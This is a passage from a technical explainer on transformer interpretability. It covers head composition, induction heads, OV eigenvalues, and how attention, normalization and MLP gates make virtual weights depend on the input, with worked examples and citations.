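In the last row, W_q and W_k are the OV matrices of the heads that feed the query and the key. With 12 first-layer heads, the scores of one second-layer head have 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms.

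Researchers call the second row Q-composition and the third K-composition. V-composition, where the later head reads the earlier one's output through W_V, produces a virtual attention head. According to *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), Q- and K-composition act on the two sides of the attention score, while V-composition changes the information that the later head moves. The matrices in the last column of the table are fixed, so researchers can compare heads without running any text. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, do so for every pair of heads in different layers of GPT-2 small.

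K-composition can produce behaviour that no single head has. Suppose a first-layer head always attends to the previous token, and M gives a high value when its two inputs are the same token. The score between positions i and j is then x_iᵀ M x_{j−1}, which is high when the token just before j matches the token at i. In the text "In New York, New", the last "New" scores highest with "York", because "York" follows the earlier "New". A head that uses this score and copies the token it attends to will predict "York" again. Elhage and colleagues named such heads induction heads.

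Q- and K-composition don't reduce to virtual heads the way V-composition does. Their terms add up to attention scores, but softmax then exponentiates the scores and normalizes each row, so the attention pattern isn't a sum of separate patterns, one for each term.

### Eigenvalues of a complete head

Eigenvalues of the OV matrix are a common summary of what a head copies. If W_OV y = λy and λ is positive, a head that reads the direction y writes more of y. Elhage and colleagues similarly use the eigenvalues of W_U W_OV W_E to detect heads that raise the logits of the tokens they attend to. However, the eigenvalues of the complete operator A ⊗ W_OV can hide the copying altogether.

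If Au = αu and W_OV y = λy, then (A ⊗ W_OV)(u ⊗ y) = αλ(u ⊗ y). The eigenvalues of the head's operator are all the products of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of W_OV, counted with repeats, even if A has too few eigenvectors to form a basis. In a left-to-right model, the entries of A above the diagonal are zero, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which are each position's attention to itself. In the three-token example, these are 1, ½ and 0. The eigenvalues of W are √2 and −√2, so those of A ⊗ W are √2, −√2, √2/2, −√2/2, 0 and 0.

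Suppose a head attends only to the previous token, except at the first position, which has no previous token and attends to itself. The diagonal of A is then 1 followed by zeros. If n = 2,048, d = 768, and W_OV has 64 nonzero eigenvalues, all large and positive, then the lifted weight I_n ⊗ W_OV has 131,072 nonzero eigenvalues. The head's complete operator has only 64, all due to the first position, and its other 1,572,800 eigenvalues are zero. Yet its rank is 131,008, almost the same as that of the lifted weight, so the head still moves plenty of information. Its other eigenvalues are zero because, except at the first position, the head never returns information to the position it came from, and an eigenvector must be mapped to a multiple of itself. We should therefore use the eigenvalues of W_OV to find out whether a head copies.

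The eigenvalues of the complete operator are useful for studying repeated mixing. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, ask whether the vectors at different positions must grow more alike as a transformer gets deeper. They study a simplified model that repeatedly applies one attention layer with the same A and weights. Adding the residual connection changes each eigenvalue from αλ to 1 + αλ, and the largest of these in absolute value determines the sequence's long-run behavior. In this model, the vectors at all positions always approach a common direction without the residual connection, but with it they may not, depending on the eigenvalues of the value and output weights. The proof assumes that every entry of A is positive, as in image models without a mask, so it doesn't cover models with a causal mask.

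### When the mixing of positions is fixed

If A doesn't depend on the text, then neither does A ⊗ W_OV, and the complete operator is as fixed as the weights. Convolution, the basic operation of many image-recognition networks, is the best-known case. At each position, a convolution adds up the vectors at certain relative positions, or offsets, after multiplying each by a matrix that belongs to its offset. A convolution over text might use one matrix for the current token and another for the previous one. Elhage and colleagues write the operation as

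Σ_v A^v ⊗ W_v

where v runs over the offsets, W_v is the matrix for offset v, and A^v is a pattern that always attends to the position at that offset. Each term has the form of an attention head, so a set of heads with purely positional patterns is a convolution, apart from the edges of the sequence, where some offsets point outside it. In the other direction, we can view an ordinary attention layer as a convolution whose offsets are flexible. A head that attends to the previous verb has no fixed offset, but its OV matrix plays the same role as W_v.

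The formula needs one head for each offset, and in general fewer are not enough. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) proves that K² heads with relative position encodings can express any K × K convolution on individual pixels, provided the heads have enough dimensions, and gives matching lower bounds on the number of heads. A 3 × 3 convolution thus takes nine heads. Image models usually cut the picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token, so large convolutions need fewer heads than they would on individual pixels. By the paper's formula, nine heads are enough for any kernel up to 33 × 33 when the patches are 16 pixels wide.

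Other architectures fix the mixing of positions by design. *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) lists several, including MLP-Mixer and gMLP, whose weights for mixing positions stay the same after training. FNet, also on the list, replaces attention with a two-dimensional Fourier transform. The transform is a Kronecker product of one Fourier matrix for positions and another for coordinates, and it has no learned weights. MLP-Mixer's mixing step contains a nonlinear function, so the layer isn't a single matrix even though its weights are fixed.

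Language models perform considerably worse with fixed mixing. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) introduces a transformer called MixiT, in which a random matrix chosen before training replaces each attention pattern. The paper compares MixiT with a standard transformer and with a model called Frozen-QK, which keeps its query and key matrices at their random starting values but still computes attention from the text.

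| Test | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a value by its key (accuracy) | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens (accuracy) | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Modular addition (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews (accuracy) | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Wikipedia text (log perplexity, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

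MixiT matches or beats the standard model on addition and sentiment but fails at retrieval, where the right position to attend to varies with the text. Frozen-QK does nearly as well as the standard model on retrieval, even though its query and key matrices are untrained. So on these tasks, an attention pattern that responds to the text matters far more than training the weights that compute it. Because a language model's attention also depends on the text, we can't reduce it to a fixed operator without losing much of the model's ability.

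### OV matrices that vary with distance

Writing a head as A ⊗ W_OV also assumes that the head transforms a token's content in the same way at any distance. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), a popular way to encode position, satisfy this assumption. They rotate queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, which makes the attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. They don't rotate the values, so they affect only A.

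García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, extend the rotation to the values. Their method rotates the value at position j by a matrix R_j before the head averages the values, and then undoes the rotation R_i at the destination i. What remains is a rotation R_δ that depends only on the offset δ = j − i. The matrix that acts on a token's content is now W_O R_δ W_V, and the head's operator becomes

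Σ_δ (A ⊙ S^δ) ⊗ W_O R_δ W_V

Here S^δ is 1 where the source is at offset δ from the destination and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication, so A ⊙ S^δ keeps only the attention at that offset. The single Kronecker product has become a sum with one term per offset. This sum resembles the formula for convolution, except that each offset's contribution still depends on the text.

In the three-token example, suppose that W_V = W, W_O is the identity, and each step of distance adds a quarter turn. The third position attends only to the second token, one step back, so the rotation changes what it receives from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The second position receives (1½, 0) instead of (½, 1), because the rotation affects only the half that comes from the first token. The first position attends to itself and still receives (0, 2).

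García-Castellanos and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with and without the change on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text. At 354 million parameters, the change raised the score on a set of few-shot tasks from 0.166 to 0.186, but lowered perplexity at the training length of 1,024 tokens only slightly, from 15.64 to 15.52. Perplexity fell much more on longer texts, from 48.6 to 18.4 at 4,096 tokens, with a standard correction for long inputs applied to both models. They also report that DeepSeek-V4, a recent large language model, uses the same operation for a different reason. It shares one compressed representation between keys and values, so the rotation meant for the keys is also applied to the values, and the model has to undo it at the output.

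The parameters still fix each matrix W_O R_δ W_V, so we can compute it without any text. But W_O W_V is only the matrix for offset zero, so in a model with rotated values it describes what a position copies from itself and may not describe well what the position copies from other tokens. The weight product of a virtual attention head now contains two rotations, one for each attention step, with the second head's W_V and the first head's W_O between them. A single product W²W¹ therefore no longer describes the pair of heads, because the same source and destination can have a different matrix for each intermediate position.

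## Why a fixed weight does not describe what happens on a particular input

The lifted weight I_n ⊗ W_OV is the same for every text of n tokens, so it can't show whether a head attends to a token in a particular text. In the "New York City" example, the largest entry in the head's token-to-token table is 4, for the logit of "City" when the head attends to "New". With the attention pattern used there, this entry adds 4 to the logit of "City" at the first position, 2 at the second and nothing at the third. The table alone therefore doesn't show that the head promotes "City" after "New" has appeared.

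### A head whose output doesn't double with its input

In that example we chose the attention pattern by hand. Suppose instead that the head computes its own pattern, with W_QK equal to the identity and unscaled scores, so that each score is the dot product of two stream vectors. The OV matrix W still has rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), and the text has two tokens, with vectors x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0, 1).

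At the second position, the scores are x_2 · x_1 = 0 and x_2 · x_2 = 1. Softmax turns them into 1/(1 + e) = 0.269 and e/(1 + e) = 0.731. Since Wx_1 = (0, 2) and Wx_2 = (1, 0), the head writes 0.269 (0, 2) + 0.731 (1, 0) = (0.731, 0.538).

Now double both stream vectors. The scores quadruple to 0 and 4, and almost all the attention moves to the second token.

| At the second position | Original input | Doubled input |
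|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0 and 1 | 0 and 4 |
| Attention pattern | (0.269, 0.731) | (0.018, 0.982) |
| Output of I ⊗ W | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Output of the head | (0.731, 0.538) | (1.964, 0.072) |

A linear map would have doubled the head's output to (1.462, 1.076). Instead, the second coordinate falls by 87%. No fixed matrix can produce both outputs, even though W and W_QK are the same in both columns.

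The amount of attention a token receives also depends on which other tokens are present. If we insert a token with the vector (0, 3) between the original two, its score with the last token is 3. The last token's attention to itself then drops from 0.731 to 0.114, although its score with itself is still 1. A large entry in the fixed table of scores, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, therefore doesn't guarantee that a head will attend to a token. Elhage and colleagues point out that entries in this table also aren't comparable between queries, and they see no clearly right way to normalize the rows. Adding 10 to every score in one query's row leaves its attention pattern unchanged, so only differences within a row matter.

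### Freezing the attention pattern

Elhage and colleagues deal with this dependence by imagining that we run the model twice. In the first run, we record the attention pattern of every head. In the second, we use the recorded patterns instead of computing them. In an attention-only model without normalization, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

The frozen model matches the real one on the recorded text, but generally not on other text. If we freeze the attention pattern at (0.269, 0.731) and double the input, the frozen head writes (1.462, 1.076), whereas the real head writes (1.964, 0.072).

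Differentiating the head's output shows what freezing leaves out. The output is vec(Y) = (A ⊗ W) vec(X), where A depends on X, so the product rule gives

d vec(Y) = (A ⊗ W) d vec(X) + (dA ⊗ W) vec(X)

The first term is the change in what the head moves while its attention stays the same. The second is the effect of moving attention from some tokens to others, and freezing drops it. If S_ij is the score between positions i and j, softmax gives

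dA_ij = A_ij (dS_ij − Σ_k A_ik dS_ik)

Attention to a token therefore grows only if its score rises by more than the attention-weighted average.

The dropped term can be large enough to reverse the direction of a change. In the two-token example, scaling the input up slightly changes the output at the following rates, where a rate of 1 means that a 1% larger input adds 0.01:

| Term | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
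|---|---|---|
| Kept: (A ⊗ W) d vec(X) | 0.731 | 0.538 |
| Dropped: (dA ⊗ W) vec(X) | 0.393 | −0.786 |
| Total | 1.124 | −0.249 |

When the input is 10% larger, the frozen head outputs (0.804, 0.592), while the real head outputs (0.847, 0.505). The second coordinate rises for the frozen head but falls for the real one.

The dropped term is smallest when a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, because a small change in the scores then barely alters the attention pattern. The scores can still matter in this case, as in Elhage and colleagues' example of an induction head that attends strongly to one token because of the token just before it. Gradient-based methods would assign little credit to the scores and so hide the crucial role of that earlier token. Adding the dropped term back wouldn't solve this, since it is close to zero.

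Current methods nevertheless often freeze the attention patterns. An attribution graph, for example, shows which interpretable features influenced each other on one prompt, but its standard form treats the attention patterns as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains the patterns themselves by interactions between features and adds this information to the graph.

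### Layer normalization

Before each read, layer normalization subtracts the mean μ of the stream vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds a learned bias:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Of these four steps, only the division depends on the input in a way that we can't absorb into fixed weights. Subtracting the mean is multiplication by the fixed matrix P = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is a column of d ones. If a linear layer Wx + b follows the normalization, we can replace its weights and bias by

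W_eff = W diag(γ) P and b_eff = b + Wβ

and compute (1/σ) W_eff x + b_eff. Researchers call this folding. Programmers' notes on the HookedTransformer software, *further comments*, observe that γ and W never need to be treated as separate objects, and the software folds them by default when it loads a trained model. We can also subtract the mean earlier, by applying P to every matrix that writes to the stream. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, provide a framework for deciding when a network allows this. What remains is RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without subtracting their mean. Many newer models use RMSNorm from the start.

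Over a whole sequence, folding leaves

diag(s(X)) ⊗ W_eff

plus n copies of the bias, where s_i(X) = 1/σ_i is the scale at position i. Every position still uses the same W_eff, but multiplies the result by a number of its own. For the three vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), RMSNorm gives scales of √2, √2 and 1. With the usual W, the outputs are (0, 2√2), (√2, 0) and (1, 2).

These scales can differ greatly in trained models. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that the stream vector at the first position in GPT-2 Medium is typically close to ten times as long as the others. Its length grows from about 500 to 3,600 in a single layer. After normalization, a unit written at that position has far less effect through the same virtual weight than a unit written elsewhere.

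Normalization also changes the result of the doubling example. Doubling a vector halves the scale factor that RMSNorm applies to it, so the normalized vector stays the same. With RMSNorm before the head, the original and doubled inputs both produce the attention pattern (0.119, 0.881) and the output (1.246, 0.337), so the output stays the same instead of doubling.

Researchers often record the scales on one text and hold them constant, as they do with attention patterns. This breaks the logits down exactly into contributions from each component, but it doesn't give the effect of removing a component, because removal changes the scale for everything that remains. Suppose the final stream vector is (1, 1) and one head wrote (0, 1) of it. With the scale frozen at 1, the head's contribution is (0, 1). If we remove what the head wrote, (1, 0) is left, and RMSNorm turns this into (1.414, 0). The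 head's real effect was therefore (1, 1) − (1.414, 0) = (−0.414, 1), which includes a reduction in the first coordinate even though the head wrote nothing there.

Baroni and colleagues measured this discrepancy for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For each head, they calculated its contribution to the logit of the correct next token under a frozen scale. They then removed the head's output from the final stream and measured how much that logit changed. On average, the two values differed by 49% of the size of the actual change.

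The discrepancy disappeared in a version of the model without normalization. Such models are built by replacing each σ with a constant, one normalization layer at a time, and training the model briefly after each replacement. Replacing all of them at once ruined the model. For GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, the version without normalization had a loss of 2.505 on held-out web text, compared with 2.480 for a copy trained equally long with normalization intact. The models without normalization aren't exact substitutes for the originals. They are overconfident, and on one dataset a few sequences raised the XL version's average loss to 130.

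Some neurons even appear to depend on the scale for their entire function. Confidence neurons in the last MLP layer have large output weights, which lengthen the stream vector. Normalization then shrinks everything else in the vector, making the prediction less confident. The virtual weights from these neurons to the logits, W_U W_out, don't show this effect, because they are almost equal for all the logits and softmax ignores any amount added to every logit. When Baroni and colleagues fixed three of these neurons at their average values in GPT-2 Medium, the loss rose, but the same intervention had no effect in the version without normalization.

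Normalization causes no problem in two cases. Batch normalization, a different method that is rare in language models, uses fixed averages once training ends, so we can fold all of it into the weights. In the first attention layer, if the stream contains only token embeddings, we can normalize each column of W_E in advance, as Elhage and colleagues do for their one-layer models.

### Gates in the MLP layers

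An MLP layer's nonlinear function has a similar effect, but acts on each neuron separately. The simplest such function is ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Let w_kᵀ be row k of W_in, and u_k be column k of W_out. Ignoring biases, neuron k adds u_k w_kᵀ x to the stream if w_kᵀ x is positive, and otherwise adds nothing. We can express this with a gate g_k that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. For the whole sequence, the layer becomes

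Σ_k diag(g_k(X)) ⊗ u_k w_kᵀ

where g_k(X) lists neuron k's gate at each of the n positions. Each term combines an input-dependent set of gates with a fixed matrix of rank one. The block for position i is the sum of u_k w_kᵀ over the neurons that are on there, so two positions with different active neurons have different blocks.

Multiplying W_out by W_in would amount to leaving every gate open, which can give a completely wrong answer. Take two neurons with input weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and let both write (1, 0). The product W_out W_in is then zero, since the two input vectors cancel. But the layer computes the absolute difference between the two coordinates:

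| Input | Neuron that is on | Output of the layer | Output of W_out W_in |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | first | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | second | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The expanded weights of the boundary detector in InceptionV1 failed in the same way.

Doubling the input to this layer doubles its output, because the gates don't change. The layer still isn't linear. The first two inputs add up to the third, but their outputs add up to (2, 0), while the third input's output is (0, 0).

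GPT-2 and many other models use GeLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. It multiplies a neuron's input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula above still holds, but the gates now take values between 0 and 1. An input of 1 gives a gate of 0.84, and an input of −1 gives 0.16. To freeze the gates for one text, we have to record one for every neuron at every position.

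MLP layers and attention heads have more in common than these formulas suggest. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, write both as φ(S)U, where S is a set of scores, φ is a nonlinear function and U is a set of vectors to add up. In an attention head, φ is softmax and the vectors come from the tokens in the text. In an MLP layer, φ is ReLU or a similar function, and the vectors are the columns of W_out, which are the same for every text. Their method, UNPACK, uses this form to trace credit for a prediction backwards through both kinds of component.

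### Comparing paths after freezing

Attention, normalization and MLP gates all change the factor to the left of the ⊗ sign, while the matrix on the right contains only parameters.

| Component | Operator on a text X | Recorded when we freeze it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | A(X) ⊗ W_OV | attention pattern |
| Normalization and a linear layer | diag(s(X)) ⊗ W_eff | one scale per position |
| MLP layer | Σ_k diag(g_k(X)) ⊗ u_k w_kᵀ | one gate per neuron and position |

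Path expansion therefore works for a complete transformer once we freeze all three. Consider a path from a token through a head and then through neuron k of a later MLP layer to the logits. If D_1, D_2 and D_3 are the diagonal matrices of scales before the head, the MLP layer and the unembedding, and G_k = diag(g_k), the path's operator is

D_3 G_k D_2 A D_1 ⊗ W_U u_k w_kᵀ W_OV W_E

with the learned factors γ and the subtraction of the mean already folded into the weights, and the biases left out. The token-to-token table on the right is the same for every text. Entry (i, j) on the left is the number by which this text multiplies the table when information passes from position j to position i. It is zero if neuron k is off at position i or if the head doesn't attend from i to j.

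Without freezing, we can't easily compare the sizes of two virtual weights that involve different layers. A virtual weight of 4 read at a scale of 0.1 adds 0.4 per unit of activation, while a virtual weight of 1 read at a scale of 0.5 adds 0.5. Elhage and colleagues say the main drawback of their treatment of normalization is that we can't simply compare virtual attention heads built from different layers. Recording the scales on a text lets us compare the weights for that text, but another text may reverse their order.

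*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models (2025)* tests whether a single linear map can reproduce a model's output for a given input, using two sizes each of the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 language models. The method computes the model's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input, while holding selected parts of the network constant. Multiplying this "detached" Jacobian by the input reproduced the model's output with a relative error of around 10⁻⁶, but the ordinary Jacobian didn't reproduce it.

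For the two-token head, the ordinary derivative does not add up to the output. Multiplying the head's Jacobian by the input gives the total rate of change from before, (1.124, −0.249). The kept term alone gives (0.731, 0.538), which is exactly the head's output, so the frozen operator accounts for the output on this input. However, it predicts the effect of small changes badly, which the Jacobian does predict.

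Adding up the effects of paths also becomes unreliable when we change several at once. Tan and colleagues show that if two paths change a component's input by small amounts m_1 and m_2, their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects by approximately m_1ᵀ Q m_2, where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the measured result with respect to that input. With ReLU, the interaction can be abrupt. If a neuron switches on only when its input exceeds 1, two paths that each supply 0.6 do nothing separately but produce an activation of 0.2 together, so no independent score for each path can represent both their separate and joint effects.

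Removing normalization doesn't solve the problem either. Attribution patching uses first derivatives to estimate the effect of replacing one activation with another, and many researchers had blamed normalization for its errors. Baroni and colleagues tested the method in GPT-2 Small on 480 prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object, and found it no more accurate without normalization than with it. They attribute the remaining errors to the model's other nonlinear parts.

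### Virtual weights built from a prompt

Researchers at Google use the term "virtual weights" for matrices that depend on the input by design. The abstract of *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi and Wunder, 2025) describes information from a prompt as "virtual weight vectors and virtual weight matrices", which are changes to a model's weights that would have the same effect as part of the prompt. In the longer version of the paper, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) call these changes token patches.

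The idea comes from a theorem by Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. Suppose that an attention layer outputs a at some token when we leave out part of the prompt, and a + δ when we include it. We want to change the next matrix, W_in, by some M so that the shortened prompt gives the same result as the full one. This requires (W_in + M)a = W_in(a + δ), or Ma = W_in δ. Many matrices satisfy this equation. As long as a isn't zero, the one with the smallest Frobenius norm is

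M = W_in δ aᵀ / ‖a‖²

It has rank one and does not change the layer's response to any vector orthogonal to *a*. This version of the formula assumes that there is no skip connection around the MLP layer. With a skip connection, we also have to add δ to the layer's output bias.

In the two-token example with W_in set to the identity, the second position can attend only to itself once the first token is removed, so a = (1, 0). With the first token present, the head's output is (0.731, 0.538), so δ = (−0.269, 0.538), and the virtual weight matrix M has rows (−0.269, 0) and (0.538, 0). On the doubled input, the rows of M become (−0.018, 0) and (0.036, 0). The model's parameters are the same for both inputs, but M is about 15 times smaller on the doubled one.

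The model never computes M, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the change in weights implicit. They distinguish their approach from circuit analysis, which studies the computation the model actually performs. Their theorem guarantees the same output but does not show how the heads produced δ.

The matrix M also depends on the token. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) shows that each position and each block of the model has its own update. If we place one layer's updates along the diagonal of an nd × nd matrix, the diagonal blocks generally differ, so the matrix isn't a lifted weight.

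Mazzawi and colleagues look for a single matrix that works at every position. From a set of example tokens, they collect the attention outputs a_i without the instruction and the changes δ_i that the instruction causes, and choose the matrix Δ that best maps each a_i to δ_i in the least-squares sense:

Δ = (Σ δ_i a_iᵀ)(Σ a_i a_iᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the vectors a_i span the whole space, so in practice it is approximated. The new weight matrix, W_in(I + Δ), is the same for every token, and I_n ⊗ W_in(I + Δ) is a lifted weight. But the new matrix still depends on the instruction and examples used to build it, whereas a product such as W_U W_OV W_E depends only on the model.

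The method was tested on Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Ten examples were enough to replace the instruction to add or multiply three single-digit numbers, and the changed model reached 100% accuracy on new numbers. A harder test was to store the entries of a small dictionary from the prompt in the weights, then have the model answer questions about the dictionary without seeing it.

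| Entries in the dictionary | Accuracy with the same question wordings | Accuracy with different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

Mazzawi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the fit needs better regularization, which would limit how closely it follows the examples. A differently worded question changes the attention layer's outputs, and the least-squares fit constrains Δ only on the outputs from the examples used to compute it.

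## What reading the weights of small attention-only models showed

The token-to-token matrices in a path expansion are the same for every text, so researchers can search them for patterns without running the model. Elhage and colleagues did this in 2021 for language models with zero, one and two attention layers. They left out MLP layers, which they had found much harder to understand. Most of the models had 12 heads of 64 dimensions in each layer, and one had 32 heads of 128. By comparison, GPT-3, a leading model at the time, had 96 layers and included MLPs. The small models added position information only when computing queries and keys, so the residual stream contained no position vectors.

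The zero-layer model is the product W_U W_E. It has access only to the current token, so at best it can learn how often each token follows the current one.

### Skip-trigrams

Each head in a one-layer model has two token-to-token matrices. The expanded QK matrix, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives its attention scores, and the expanded OV matrix, W_U W_OV W_E, gives its effect on the logits. Together they link an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call this triple a skip-trigram because any number of tokens can come between the first two.

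To find skip-trigrams, they fixed an earlier token and listed the largest entries for it in both matrices. In one example, when the earlier token is "Israel" and the current token is "K", the head raises the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. In another, the tokenizer treats "Ralph" as a single token when a space precedes it, but splits it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

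The two matrices also explain a type of mistake. A head's effect on a logit is its attention to the earlier token times an entry of the OV matrix, and that entry doesn't depend on the current token. Suppose that "in" gives half of its attention to an earlier "keep", and "at" gives it 0.4. Suppose also that full attention to "keep" adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay". The head then adds

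| Text so far | to "mind" | to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | 2 | 1.5 |
| "keep … at" | 1.6 | 1.2 |

A head that promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". This is unavoidable because the table has rank one, so the products of its two diagonals are always equal (here 2 × 1.2 = 1.5 × 1.6). A second head could separate the two phrases. The direct path could make "bay" less likely after "in", but it would do so whether or not the text contained "keep". Elhage and colleagues often saw such "bugs" in their models, though they didn't measure how much the bugs reduced prediction accuracy.

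A list of skip-trigrams still doesn't fully describe a one-layer model, because tokens compete for a head's attention. *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a language of four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The last letter depends on the combination of the first two. If each of those two letters contributed separately to the preference for T over F, the totals for A with C and B with D would have to be positive, and the totals for A with D and B with C negative. This is impossible because each pair of totals includes all four letters once, so both pairs add up to the same number.

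Two heads can solve the problem. One attends to B if it is present and writes nothing. If the string starts with A, this head attends to the second letter and writes T for C or F for D. The other head writes nothing when the string starts with A and handles the strings that start with B. The first head's OV table has an entry linking C to T, but that entry has no effect in BCQF. Chris Olah replied that this is competition between skip-trigrams, and compared it to one protein blocking another from binding, though both still have a binding affinity. According to the post, an attempt to test the idea found that skip-trigrams and pairs of adjacent tokens described one-layer language models "somewhat but not excellently".

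Behaviour can also spread over several heads. *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* describes a one-layer model whose task requires the information copied from one token to depend on other tokens. This pushes the model towards a solution in which heads attending to different tokens interfere with each other, so the table for a single head can be misleading. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary work at Anthropic on this problem in *Progress on Attention*.

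Elhage and colleagues compare reading these tables to reading the weights of a giant linear regression, which has well-known difficulties. If two tokens nearly always occur together, training can split a weight between them in many ways that give almost the same predictions. A head may have a zero entry because another head already attends to the same token and has the needed effect. And since scores in the QK matrix are comparable only within one query's row, ranking all the scores together doesn't show which links are strongest.

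The weights also don't show whether an entry is useful or a bug. We know that "keep in bay" is wrong because we know English. The Alignment Forum post cites this dependence on the data as a reason to doubt methods that ignore the input distribution. Olah replies that an explanation tied to one set of texts may fail on others, and that safety depends on how models behave on unfamiliar inputs.

### Testing whether a head copies

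With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one expanded OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. A one-layer model with 12 heads has 24 expanded OV and QK matrices, with 60 billion entries in total. Elhage and colleagues therefore kept the matrices in factored form. The two factors of an expanded OV matrix, W_U W_O and W_V W_E, have 6.4 million entries together. Multiplying W_U W_O by one column of W_V W_E gives the effect of one token on all 50,000 logits.

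Much of what they found was copying, in which attending to a token raises that token's own logit. To detect it automatically, they checked whether the eigenvalues of the expanded OV matrix were mostly positive. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, write the resulting score as

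Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative.

The head in the "New York City" model has a 3 × 3 table W_U W W_E. The table's nonzero eigenvalues, 2.47 and −6.47, are those of the smaller matrix W W_E W_U, which has rows (2, −2) and (−2, −6). The score is therefore −4/8.94, or −0.45, so the head mostly does the opposite of copying. The diagonal of the table also suggests this, since only "York" raises its own logit.

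By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copy to a significant extent, which matched what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables. The test can be wrong about individual tokens, though. For example, the matrix

```
[  4   3 ]
[ -2  -1 ]
```

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so its score is a perfect 1. Yet attending to the second token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so a positive total only guarantees that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues considered other measures, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, but none seemed clearly right. In slightly larger models, they also saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense instead of individual tokens.

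Bhargav and Gu applied the score to a three-layer transformer with MLP layers. The model predicts sequences of vectors in which each vector is a multiple of the previous one plus a constant. The heads in the last layer had negative scores and QK matrices that resembled the identity, so each head attended to vectors similar to the current one and subtracted them. To check this, they replaced the QK matrices of five heads with low-rank approximations of the identity, and the model's error stayed at 0.0001. This test is better evidence for their reading of the QK matrices than the score alone.

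### Measuring how strongly two heads connect

A two-layer model has 144 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair can connect through the later head's queries, keys or values. To find the important connections, Elhage and colleagues calculated a composition score. For K-composition it is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK belongs to the later head, W_OV belongs to the earlier one, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. For Q-composition we transpose W_QK, and for V-composition we replace it with the later head's OV matrix. The score is 0 if the later head reads nothing that the earlier head writes, and it can't exceed 1.

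If both matrices have rank one, the score is the absolute cosine between the direction the earlier head writes and the direction the later head reads. The squared cosine between random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d. Random matrices of higher rank give the same average for the squared score, so a typical score between unrelated heads is about 1/√d, or 0.036 when d = 768. Elhage and colleagues estimated this baseline from random matrices of the same shape and subtracted it. Most pairs of heads scored well below the baseline.

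The score uses only the weights, but we can define it for the heads' complete operators as well. The Frobenius norm of a Kronecker product is the product of the two norms, so for V-composition the ratio splits into

‖A²A¹‖ / (‖A²‖ ‖A¹‖) × ‖W²W¹‖ / (‖W²‖ ‖W¹‖)

where the superscripts again label layers. The first factor depends on the attention patterns and therefore on the text. The second is the ordinary composition score. In the three-token example with the same head in both layers, the factors are 0.58 and 0.57, and their product is 0.33. Another text would change the first number but not the second.

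For K-composition, the later head's QK matrix acts on each position separately, so the complete operators are I_n ⊗ W_QK and A¹ ⊗ W¹. The position factor is 1/√n for any attention pattern. A K-composition score is therefore the same whether the earlier head attends to the previous token or to the first one, so identifying what the earlier head does also requires looking at its attention patterns.

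### Induction heads

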